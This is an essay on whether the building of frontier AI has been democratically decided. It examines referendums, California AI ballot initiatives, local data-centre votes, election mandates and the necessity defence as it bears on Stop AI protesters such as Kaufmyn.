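Sweden's referendum of 23 March 1980 produced a less clear decision. Voters could choose among three ways of giving up nuclear power, but could not vote to keep it permanently. Options 1 and 2 allowed the country to run up to 12 reactors and then phase them out as its need for electricity permitted, but option 2 added public ownership of large power plants. Option 3 would have closed the six reactors then running within ten years. Option 2 won with 39.1 per cent, just ahead of option 3 with 38.7 per cent. Option 1 got 18.9 per cent, and the remaining voters cast blank ballots.

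The result of Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power was only advisory, but the parties had promised to follow it, and parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. In 2010, with ten reactors still running, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace them. Parliament was entitled to change the policy, but the episode shows how little an advisory vote can bind later politicians. The options on a ballot also limit what voters can decide. All three options on Sweden's ballot phased out nuclear power, and a ballot on frontier AI would be similarly flawed if it offered three ways of regulating the technology but no way of stopping it.

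### The AI measures that never reached the ballot

Voters have rarely had a direct say on technologies with as many uses as electricity or the personal computer, according to Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*. They also mention nuclear energy, but voters in Austria and Sweden did have a direct say on that.

California looked likely to become an exception for AI in 2026. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* describes the proposals that campaigners had filed by late 2025. OpenAI and the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, each filed one about protecting children from chatbots. Another would have set up a board with the power to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company, which could have undone OpenAI's restructuring. Alexander Oldham,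 an East Bay resident who had never worked on a political campaign, filed the other two.

One of Oldham's proposals probably came closer than anything else that year to putting frontier AI to a public vote. It would have created an AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026), companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could have limited the expansion if a company's safety plan was inadequate. The commission would also have issued "capability licenses", according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

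Officials cleared Oldham to start collecting signatures on 4 February 2026. He needed 546,651 of them within 180 days. California campaigns in 2024 spent an average of about $15 per required signature, and at that rate he would have needed more than $8 million. He gave up after three weeks, and Hackeling notified county officials on 26 February (*Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection*, 2026). According to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), Oldham said that OpenAI had pressured him into dropping both measures after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee. He said he had written the measures himself, with legal help from chatbots.

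If Californians had passed the measure, a public body could have refused to let a company make its models more capable. No American law gives a public body that power now. If they had defeated it, critics of the protesters could have cited a vote against restricting frontier AI. That vote would have been weaker evidence that voters approved of frontier AI because, as Klaus and colleagues point out, Californians tend to vote no when unsure.

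The lack of a vote is weak evidence of what Californians want, because most initiatives fail. Since 1911, campaigners have submitted 2,152 initiatives. Of these, 401 reached the ballot and about 140 passed, or roughly one in 15 of those submitted. Even rich backers can struggle. In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they were merging their rival measures on children and chatbots (Common Sense Media, 2026). In August, an initiative on that subject failed for lack of signatures (Hackeling, 2026, *Failure of 2013, Related to Artificial Intelligence and Child Safety*).

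Americans considered 146 statewide measures in the 2026 election cycle. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) lists abortion, guns, wealth taxes, redistricting and LGBTQ rights among the subjects. None appears to have been about whether companies should build frontier AI.

Switzerland, which holds more national referendums than any other country, may vote on an initiative that would oblige online platforms, search engines and companies whose AI systems generate content to protect people's fundamental rights (Swiss Federal Chancellery, 2026). Its supporters have until 3 September 2027 to collect the 100,000 signatures needed for a vote, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. The vote would not decide whether anyone should train a more capable model.

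### Votes on data centres

Americans have voted many times on AI data centers. Port Washington, a Wisconsin city of about 12,000 people, apparently held the first such vote on 7 April 2026, according to Katzenberger's *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (2026). Vantage Data Centers was building a campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. Residents passed a measure that requires voter approval for tax incentives, as MultiState explains, so a developer that forgoes them can still build. In *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*, Krawczyk expected more communities to follow.

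On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks the results down by type.

| What voters did on 3 November 2026 | Measures |
| --- | --- |
| Approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
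| Refused to rezone land, permit data centres on a site or uphold terms for a project | 6 |
| Gave non-binding advice against data centres | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for new developments | 1 |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Costello and Nissley (2026) reported in *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* that Trenton residents collected signatures for a city charter amendment banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Developers succeeded only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review requirement for industrial projects.

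Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 per cent of voters opposed development and that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures.

Most of these votes were fully democratic decisions. The nine advisory votes fail the third test because councils can ignore them. The others had legal effect, and some dealt with a particular site. Janesville, Wisconsin, owns the land where General Motors once built cars, and a developer wanted to build an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings there, according to Ballotpedia. Residents voted to require voter approval for any project on the site costing more than $450 million. If the developer persists, residents will face much the same question as the imaginary town that voted on its bridge.

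A community can also reject a data centre and still get it. In September 2025 the elected board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a huge campus that OpenAI and Oracle wanted to use. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. Within weeks the board agreed to a settlement that let the campus go ahead, and the developer promised about $14 million for local causes such as fire services and farmland preservation. The developer used lawful means, but residents who had welcomed the refusal did not get to vote on the settlement.

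### What a vote on a building decides

None of the 41 measures put the training of frontier models to a vote. Trenton's ban covers large data centres whatever they are used for. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land use. A voter could object to all of these and still want OpenAI to build its next model elsewhere, so the combined results are not a vote for Stop AI's ban.

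Local voters could decide on data centres only for their own area, and a developer can usually go to another town. The United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, and fewer than 50 had voted on data centres by the end of November.

However, enough local refusals could slow AI down. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that restricting data centre construction could substantially affect AI capacity. A 25-megawatt limit would allow an ordinary business's computers but not the sites where companies now train frontier models, which need far more power. Campaigners also want to extend the limits to whole states. One group hopes to put a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts on Ohio's statewide ballot in 2027, and a Massachusetts proposal for 2028 would require two thirds of a local electorate to approve each data centre, according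 to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*.

Italy's experience is some evidence that voters can reject a technology by voting on where to put it. In November 1987, 18 months after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three laws about nuclear power. The first let a committee of ministers choose plant sites when regional governments failed to, the second paid towns that accepted plants, and the third let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. Voters repealed all three by large majorities. None of the questions asked whether Italy should have nuclear power, but politicians took the results as a rejection of it, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactors.

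Italians voted nationally, and most understood that the argument was about nuclear power itself, while American voters have so far acted town by town, mainly for local reasons. If Ohio votes on a statewide ban in 2027 after a campaign about superintelligence, the result will be much harder to dismiss as a dispute about noise and water.

For now the local votes affect only protests in the places that held them, so they don't apply to a protest at an office door in San Francisco. Someone who chained the gates of an unlawfully built 100-megawatt data centre in Trenton would have the voters on her side, though she would still be trespassing. She would have a weaker case in Harwood, where residents had just declined to make such projects harder to build.

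### What the 2024 election said about AI

Most voters influence AI policy only by electing officials. The last national election before Kaufmyn's sit-in returned Trump to office in November 2024. In their platform for that election, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they called dangerous, and said they supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

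The critic's best electoral evidence is that a party told voters it favoured developing AI, won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and kept its specific promise. People who wanted Biden's reporting rule to survive lost fairly.

But Biden's order had not stopped companies from training models. The rest of the passage supported AI development in general and did not mention superintelligence or how much risk the party thought acceptable. The passage was also easy to miss, because it came in a section on innovation that also covered cryptocurrency and space, and none of the 20 promises at the front of the platform mentioned AI.

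Voters also had no way to show agreement with Stop AI by choosing between Kamala Harris and Trump. Harris belonged to an administration that wanted safety tests for AI and American leadership in it, and neither candidate proposed to stop companies building more capable models. The main exit poll asked people which of five issues mattered most to them: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration or foreign policy.

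### AI in the 2026 midterms

By November 2026 AI was much more prominent, partly because the industry had spent so much on the elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Crypto accounted for $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

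AI industry money went to both sides of the fight over regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, which got much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and the company's investors, wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured regulation and had received $20 million from Anthropic.

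According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), whose figures Bot Mutiny relays in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman had endorsed. It is hard to say how many Manhattan voters rejected Bores because of his law, and how many preferred Lasher for other reasons or were tired of the advertisements.

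The networks became more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested November races. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they had spent the most, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

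A political committee's win rate is poor evidence of what voters think about its cause. Fairshake, the main crypto network, boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races, but that figure mostly reflects how often it backed candidates who were going to win anyway. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The Senate race in Ohio is more informative, because one candidate made AI's infrastructure an issue. Trapnell reported that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made data centres central to his campaign and called the Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Brown won even though the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. His victory suggests that opposing data centres can help a candidate, or at least doesn't ruin their chances.

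The national result looks more like the usual reaction against a president's party than a verdict on frontier AI, because the swing was so broad. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained at least 262 state legislative seats in 33 states, many of which had no local measure on data centres. Democrats also had not campaigned on a common plan for frontier AI, since their senators were still debating what to do about it after the election.

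If the Republican victory in 2024 was a national decision to build frontier AI, the Republican defeat in the 2026 midterms may have withdrawn it. Anyone who replies that people voted in 2026 about prices and the president, not about AI, should say the same about 2024.

### How a party can win while losing every issue

Even if voters know what each party thinks about AI, and each votes for the party they agree with on most issues, the winning party can still hold the minority view on AI and even on every other issue. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this in 1976 and named it the Ostrogorski paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties.

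This example has five voters, two parties called X and Y, and three issues, one of which is AI. Party X wants to leave AI companies alone, and party Y wants to restrict them. The table shows which party each voter agrees with on each issue.

| Voter | Taxes | Immigration | AI | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Y | X | X | X |
| B | X | Y | X | X |
| C | X | X | Y | X |
| D | Y | Y | Y | Y |
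| E | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3 to 2 | Y wins 3 to 2 | Y wins 3 to 2 | X wins 3 to 2 |

Suppose five voters choose between parties X and Y, which disagree about taxes, immigration and AI. Voters A, B and C each agree with party X on two of the three issues, so they vote for it and it wins 3 to 2. But A agrees with party Y on taxes, B on immigration and C on AI, while D and E agree with party Y on everything. Party Y's position would therefore win a referendum on each issue by 3 to 2. Party X's leader would be wrong to claim, after winning the election, that voters wanted to leave AI companies alone.

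Even a party that wins by a landslide can hold the minority position on every issue. Suppose 72 of 100 voters choose party X and 28 choose party Y. The 72 split into three groups of 24, and each group disagrees with party X on a different issue. On every issue, those 24 dissenters and the 28 supporters of party Y make 52 votes against party X's position, so it would lose every referendum by 52 to 48. With three issues and voters who behave this way, the paradox becomes impossible only when the winner has at least three quarters of the vote, and Trump won just under half in 2024.

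The example assumes that people give every issue equal weight, which real voters don't. Unequal weights can make votes an even less reliable guide to opinions. If all five voters had cared only about immigration, their votes would have revealed nothing about their views on AI.

The paradox shows that most Americans could have disagreed with Trump about AI in 2024, but not that they did. A protester who claims that they did would need other evidence, such as polls. Elections also settle who may govern, even when voters disagree with the winner on particular issues. If Congress and the president had passed a law authorising frontier AI, the paradox would not have made it undemocratic. They passed no such law, so a critic who says AI was democratically decided has to treat the election itself as the decision.

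Ostrogorski wanted to replace permanent parties with temporary leagues, each devoted to a single question, so that people would not have to accept a whole programme to get one part of it. Referendums separate questions in a similar way. Austrian voters rejected Kreisky's Zwentendorf reactor in a referendum, then six months later, in May 1979, gave his party 51 per cent of the vote, the best result in its history. Without the referendum, his supporters could have called that victory a mandate to switch the reactor on.

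## What courts ask: has the legislature already chosen?

When a protester pleads necessity, the defence that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm, American judges sometimes have to rule on whether legislators have already settled the matter. If legislators have weighed that harm and accepted it, a judge will usually refuse to let a jury weigh it again. Courts have therefore had to look for much the same thing as Kaufmyn's critics, a decision by elected officials about the activity the protester objects to.

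### How the defence works

The old cases had nothing to do with politics. In one, a man killed mink out of season to save his geese, and in another, a parent kept a seriously ill child away from school without permission. *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a decision about protesters by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives the examples of prisoners who escape from a burning jail and a lost hiker who takes food from a cabin. All these people admit what they did but ask the court for an exception that legislators would have made if they had thought of the case. Legislators who make escaping from prison a crime, for example, do not intend inmates to stay in a burning jail.

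California judges explain the defence to juries with a standard instruction, CALCRIM 3403. The defendant has to prove that, more likely than not:

1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
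5. a reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

She loses if she fails to prove even one of the six. Often the jury never considers them, because she must first tell the judge what evidence she would bring, in what is called an offer of proof. The judge can exclude the defence if that evidence, even if true, would not establish it.

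The instruction makes the law look more settled than it is. California's legislators never wrote a general necessity defence into the Penal Code, so judges developed it case by case. In *In re Weller* (1985), defendants complained that a trial court had not let them use the defence. A state appeal court wrote that the defence had "an uncertain status in California law".

### When legislators have already weighed the harms

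California's instruction does not mention the legislature. The best-known statement of the condition that the legislature has not already chosen is in the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, adopted the code in 1962 for states to copy. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the criminal law is meant to prevent. But the defence is unavailable if the law already deals with the specific situation, or if a legislative purpose to exclude it "plainly appear[s]".

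The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule in 2001 to an Oakland cooperative that supplied marijuana to seriously ill people. Californians had voted in 1996 to allow medical marijuana, but Congress had classed the drug among those with no accepted medical use. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that necessity cannot succeed when the legislature itself has made a "determination of values". Congress had considered the drug and prohibited it, so the defence failed despite the patients' suffering and the state vote. Schwartz (2008) points out that the case also raised the question of whether federal courts may recognise the defence at all when Congress hasn't provided for it. State courts widely accept the defence.

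Without such a rule, each jury could decide whether to override a statute for the defendant before it. But the rule applies only if legislators have made a choice, so a judge who applies it has to say where they made it.

### Seabrook and Vermont Yankee

Protesters began to plead necessity for political reasons in the 1970s, when activists were trying to stop nuclear power plants, according to Legal Planet's *Asserting “Climate Necessity” in Defense of Civil Disobedience* (2020). One of them, Court Dorsey, was tried for criminal trespass after joining a mass occupation of the building site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. He represented himself and asked to use the state's statutory necessity defence and to present evidence that nuclear power was dangerous. The judge refused, and the jury convicted him.

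In *State v. Dorsey* (1978), the New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld the conviction, mainly because legislators had already made the decision about nuclear power. Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act. New Hampshire's legislature had set up a committee to decide, among other things, whether a proposed plant would unduly interfere with public health and safety. The legislature had also written that "undue delay in construction of any needed facilities" should be avoided. Justice William Grimes found it inconceivable that the same legislators meant nuclear power to count as a harm that justified breaking the law.

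Grimes also argued that anyone can tell whether a mink is about to eat a goose, but a jury in a nuclear case would have to choose between teams of experts on a very technical subject. He thought the defence was for obvious and generally recognised dangers, not "debatable harms". He added that opponents had argued their case before regulators and courts and could still ask legislators to change the law, and that their failure so far did not create an emergency.

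Vermont's judges disagreed about how much the legislature's choice mattered. On 8 October 1977, protesters blocked the main gate of Vermont Yankee, a nuclear plant that was about to restart after several weeks of repairs and refuelling. The trial judge excluded their evidence for a necessity defence, and a jury convicted them of trespass. In the Vermont Supreme Court's *State v. Warshow* (1979), three of the five justices upheld the convictions because the danger was not imminent. They reasoned that radiation and nuclear waste were long-term risks, so the defendants had time to try lawful alternatives. The defence covered only harm that was reasonably certain to occur, and an accident was only a possibility. The majority therefore saw no need to consider the legislature's policy.

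Justice William Hill agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had "put the cart before the horse". In his view, a judge should first ask whether the defence is available at all, and it is unavailable if there has been "a deliberate legislative choice as to the values at issue". Vermont and the federal government had both passed laws to support nuclear energy and set up bodies to regulate it. Hill inferred that they had judged its benefits to outweigh its dangers. A jury that could reconsider that judgment would be deciding policy in place of the legislature.

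Justice Franklin Billings dissented. The defendants had offered experts to testify that defects in the cooling system could lead to a meltdown within seven seconds of a failure at start-up, and he thought they should have had the chance to prove it. Even if legislators had accepted nuclear power, they had set up a regulatory system to prevent disasters, and the defendants wanted to show that the system had failed at this plant. Billings also doubted that the legislators had made the choice Hill attributed to them. One Vermont statute told an advisory panel to make people aware of a nuclear plant's potential liabilities, and another let people sue for radiation damage.

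Hill and Billings disagreed in the same way as the imaginary residents who argued over whether a council that required railings had approved the bridge. Only one of the five justices relied on a legislative choice, so *Warshow* only weakly supports the idea that regulating something amounts to approving it. It much more strongly supports refusing the defence when a danger is not imminent. OpEdNews reported that a Vermont judge cited the case in 2012 to refuse the defence to six people who had trespassed at the same plant, even though the state's Senate had voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant run beyond March 2012. By then, a federal court had ruled that the state could not close the plant over safety.

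### The Ninth Circuit's ban

In December 1989, 30 people entered a federal tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest US involvement in El Salvador's civil war. They splashed fake blood on the walls and chanted that American tax dollars should stay out of El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that three of them, Gregory Schoon, Raymond Kennon and Patricia Manning, had purely humanitarian motives, but rejected their necessity plea and convicted them.

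The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, could have upheld the convictions on the facts, but Judge Robert Boochever went further and held that necessity is never a defence to indirect civil disobedience. He reasoned first that the existence of a constitutional policy, properly adopted by elected officials, is not a legal harm, however bad a protester thinks it is. Any damage the policy did in El Salvador was too general to count.

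Boochever also argued that indirect disobedience does not prevent the harm by itself. A prisoner who runs from a burning cell saves his own life, but blocking a tax office saves nobody in El Salvador unless Congress then changes its mind. Because Congress can always change its mind, he concluded that protesters always have a legal alternative, even if it has little chance of working.

This last step is the weakest. Boochever wrote that a prisoner need not wait in a burning cell just because someone might conceivably save him. He also accepted that indirect disobedience may concern an imminent harm, so he did not base his ban on imminence. But if people will die on Friday and Congress is in recess until Monday, petitioning Congress would help them no more than waiting would help the prisoner. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed that the convictions should stand but would not join the ban. He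 thought the circuit's earlier cases prevented him from ruling out the defence altogether, and he was not sure that the defence rested only on weighing costs and benefits.

"The Demise of the Political Necessity Defense" (Cavallaro, 1993) treated the case as the end of the plea for political protesters. The law professor William Quigley objected in "The Necessity Defense in Civil Disobedience Cases: Bring in the Jury" (2003) that judges were deciding questions that belonged to jurors. Boochever himself mentioned the suspicion that courts had been demanding more evidence than usual to keep the plea away from juries, which his ban does openly.

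Kaufmyn was tried in a state court, and state courts don't have to follow *Schoon*. Rausch writes in *The Necessity Defense* (2019) that the defence generally fails for indirect disobedience in federal and some state courts, but also records exceptions. In 2016, the climate activist Ken Ward broke into a pipeline site in Washington state and closed a valve to stop oil from Canada. The trial judge refused to allow the defence. In 2019 a state appeal court ordered a new trial because Ward had offered enough evidence for a jury to consider, including evidence that his decades of lawful campaigning had achieved little.

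### Whether any law settles the matter for frontier AI

A prosecutor who wanted to rely on *Dorsey* against an AI protester would need a statute like those on nuclear power. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress declared that the country should develop atomic energy for the general welfare and required officials to decide whether each reactor was safe enough to run. Congress has done only the first of these for AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act promotes AI research but gives no official the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to build. It would be hard to say that a purpose to rule out the necessity defence "plainly appears" in that Act.

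Hill's approach requires less, since he was willing to infer a legislature's choice from promotion and regulation together. But when Kaufmyn sat down at OpenAI's door in February 2025, there was hardly any federal regulation of frontier models to support that inference. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule a month earlier.

*Schoon* could help the prosecutor more if the protester were in federal court. Boochever wrote about government policies as well as laws, and Trump had ordered his officials to promote American leadership in AI. But the Tucson protest was aimed at the government's own actions in El Salvador, whereas Stop AI's was aimed at a company. Boochever gave the example of a city council ordering workers to put a suspected carcinogen into the drinking water. He wrote that people who blocked the delivery would be engaged in direct disobedience because they would be stopping a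 particular harm. Stop AI would compare OpenAI to those workers, but OpenAI is not carrying out a council's order. The example therefore does not fit a private company well, and Boochever's ban was written for protests against "congressional policies".

In another San Francisco case, protesters against the war in Gaza chained themselves to vehicles and one another on 15 April 2024 and stopped traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge for about four hours. When seven of them went on trial in May 2026, their lawyers argued that the blockade was necessary to save lives, according to Particle.news' *Seven Activists Go on Trial Over Golden Gate Bridge Shutdown* (2026). An opinion piece in 48 Hills reports that the jury could not agree on the felony conspiracy charges and that the judge sentenced the seven to 30 days in jail for misdemeanours. Congress has repeatedly voted for military aid to Israel, so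 a judge could point to a legislative choice behind the policy they opposed, whereas Kaufmyn's prosecutors had no comparable vote on frontier AI.

California courts have another reason for refusing the plea. In *People v. Garziano* (1991), an appeal court denied it to a man who had demonstrated at an abortion clinic, because the patients were exercising a constitutional right. No court appears to have ruled that companies have a constitutional right to train AI models.

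In SB 53, California's legislators weighed the benefits of frontier AI against its dangers, which has strengthened the prosecution's position since the blockade. Hill would probably have concluded that the legislature had made its choice. Grimes might have hesitated, because SB 53 gives no Californian official the power to refuse a model, whereas New Hampshire's committee could refuse a nuclear plant. Billings would have asked what the protester was trying to prevent. The legislators had already considered a general fear of frontier AI, but if she had evidence that a particular model was about to escape because its developer had ignored its own framework, she would be describing a failure of the law they had passed.

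A federal law could settle the question more firmly. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would accept a model's catastrophic risk when the expected benefits outweigh it. Hill had to infer that kind of weighing from Vermont's nuclear laws. If the government had approved a model under the MONITOR Act, a protester who pleaded necessity would, like Dorsey, be asking a jury to overrule the officials Congress had told to decide.

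Some judges are uneasy about how little Congress has decided about AI. The chief judge of the federal trial court in San Francisco asked at a lawyers' meeting whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" on it would leave the courts to work out what to do, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

### How the plea can fail when the legislature is silent

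Even if no legislator has ever considered frontier AI, a protester still has to prove the other elements of the necessity defense. Imminence is probably the hardest. In November 2025 Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The majority in *Warshow* required a danger "threatening to occur immediately", and would have told her that three years leaves plenty of time to petition Congress. Grimes would have added that experts disagree about the danger.

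Stop AI's best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. The legal scholar Paul Robinson gave an example in *Criminal Law Defenses* (1984). A ship's crew discover a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain refuses to turn back. The ship won't be in danger of sinking for two days, but by then it will be too far from land, so the crew can only save themselves by mutinying now. Robinson argued that the law should ask whether the act is immediately necessary, not whether the harm is immediate. The Model Penal Code's section on necessity doesn't use the word "imminent", which fits his view. But the crew can see the water coming in and know how far away the shore is, while nobody can say which training run would be the last one that people could safely stop.

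Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives. The police had offered her the public sidewalk a few feet away. She could lobby, campaign for a ballot measure or support a lawsuit, such as the nonprofits' attempt to freeze development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt such suits, so she could argue that a lawsuit is not a realistic alternative. A judge who follows *Schoon* would disregard its chances of success, but one who follows the Washington court in Ward's case might let the jury hear about them.

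It is also hard to see what harm the blockade prevented, since the offices were closed that day and rival companies were training their own models. If she instead wanted to win public support, the protest depended on other people changing their minds, as in Tucson, and she could have made the same appeal from the sidewalk. A blockade that physically interrupted a dangerous training run would have a stronger case on this element, but it would also be much closer to overriding whatever permission the company had.

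A court can therefore reject a protester's plea without deciding whether anyone chose to build frontier AI, just as the *Warshow* majority never decided whether Vermont had chosen nuclear power.

### What happened to Kaufmyn's plea

Stop AI had wanted to argue necessity in court for some time. Before a trial planned for January 2025 over earlier blockades, it announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would use this defence because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". Reichstadter chained the doors that February and, before the police arrived, claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", KQED reported.

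Kaufmyn said as her trial began that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would plead necessity. The defence also wanted Sam Altman to testify, and an investigator had handed him a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reports that Judge Maria Evangelista left the trial judge to decide whether he had to appear. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF, and Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

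Altman's testimony could have helped her with one element, the reasonableness of her belief. He has said that the worst outcome of AI development is "lights out for all of us", and if the head of the company believes that, a jury might find it reasonable for a retired teacher to believe it too. But his testimony about a worst case would not have shown that it was imminent, or that a chain on his office door would prevent it.

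Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if he did not. *Civil Disobedience and the Necessity Defense* (Cohan, 2007) explains why protesters want to use the defence even when they are unlikely to win. Boochever's less sympathetic explanation was that the defence gets their political grievances discussed in a courtroom.

Public sources don't make clear how Judge Michael Begert ruled on the plea or what reasons he gave. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the guilty verdict without mentioning necessity. The Israeli news site ynet, in *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That may mean they considered the defence and rejected it, or it may just be a journalist's way of describing a conviction. The verdict doesn't show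 which, because the jury could have convicted her whether or not it considered the defence.

Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn planned to challenge the order to stay away from OpenAI, but no appeal against her convictions appears to be public. If she did appeal, a recent animal rights case might help her. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that the court refused the activist the necessity defence, but ruled that he could argue he had honestly, though wrongly, believed it applied. If jurors accepted that, they could find he lacked the specific intent that two of the charges required. One was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which Kaufmyn was also convicted of.

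The activist had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. Kaufmyn would need some evidence of her own that she believed the law permitted what she did. Prosecutors would probably quote her pretrial remark that she was willing to accept the consequences, although a person can expect to go to jail and still believe she has a good defence.

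## Whether unlawful protest overrides a decision or asks for one

The jurors who convicted Kaufmyn had to decide whether she broke the law. Her critics make a further claim in premise 2, that unlawful protest against frontier AI overrides a democratic decision. To support it, they have to name the decision Kaufmyn overrode and show that sitting in a doorway on a Saturday was enough to override it.

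### The decision behind the trespass law

The critics can point to California's trespass law, which legislators wrote in 1872 and have amended many times. Section 602 of the Penal Code forbids entering land to obstruct "any lawful business or occupation". Section 602.1 covers people who obstruct a business that is open to the public and refuse to leave. It exempts lawful union activity and anything that the state or federal constitution protects, so the legislators evidently thought about protest and decided which kinds a business has to tolerate.

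The trespass law was a democratic decision by all four tests. Elected legislators answered a stated question, the police and courts enforce their answer, and the legislature can change it next year. The law also protects everyone, so if Stop AI rents a hall and hecklers refuse to leave, the group can ask the police to remove them. Activists who ignore the law whenever they feel strongly about something keep that protection for themselves while denying it to OpenAI.

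But breaking a general law for a few hours does not repeal it. The trespass law stayed in force while Kaufmyn sat in the doorway. The police cited her, a jury convicted her, and other people's property was as well protected as before. In *Democratic Disobedience*, the Yale law professor Daniel Markovits (2005) separates the law that a protester disobeys from the law that she defies. Someone who trespasses to protest against a war disobeys the trespass law but defies the war policy. Markovits admits that the distinction has limits, because a person who robs a stranger to pay for her protests also defies the law against robbery. Like the war protester, Kaufmyn disobeyed the trespass law, but in February 2025 there was hardly any law on frontier AI for her to defy.

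How severely a court should punish her depends partly on the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's reasons for sentencing protesters the same as other trespassers. Officials who excuse justified trespassers will sometimes excuse unjustified ones by mistake, and the public may conclude that the law is optional. Others want harsher sentences for protesters, on the grounds that protesters put their own judgement on an issue above the result of the democratic process. That argument works only if the process has produced a result on the issue, so it is a poor reason to punish an AI protester more than a person who blocks a bakery. A better reason is the fear that an openly defiant protester will inspire imitators, because that danger doesn't depend on what anyone decided about AI.

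The longer a blockade lasts, the harder it is to say that it leaves the trespass law intact. An office that opens for eight hours on 250 days a year is open for 2,000 hours. A single four-hour blockade blocks it for 0.2 per cent of that time. If protesters return for four hours every working day, they block it for half the time, and the trespass law no longer protects the owner much. They have then nullified a democratic decision, the trespass law, at that address, even if there was never a democratic decision about AI.

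### Persuading a majority or raising its costs

In 1983 the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a talk in Bonn about the protests against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, later published as "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He sorted disobedience by the conviction behind it. Some people refuse to do what their conscience forbids, like the northerners who would not hand over runaway slaves. Others break the law because they believe the majority is treating a minority unjustly, as black Americans did when they sat down at segregated lunch counters. Most of the missile protesters instead thought the policy was dangerous for everyone, including the people who supported it.

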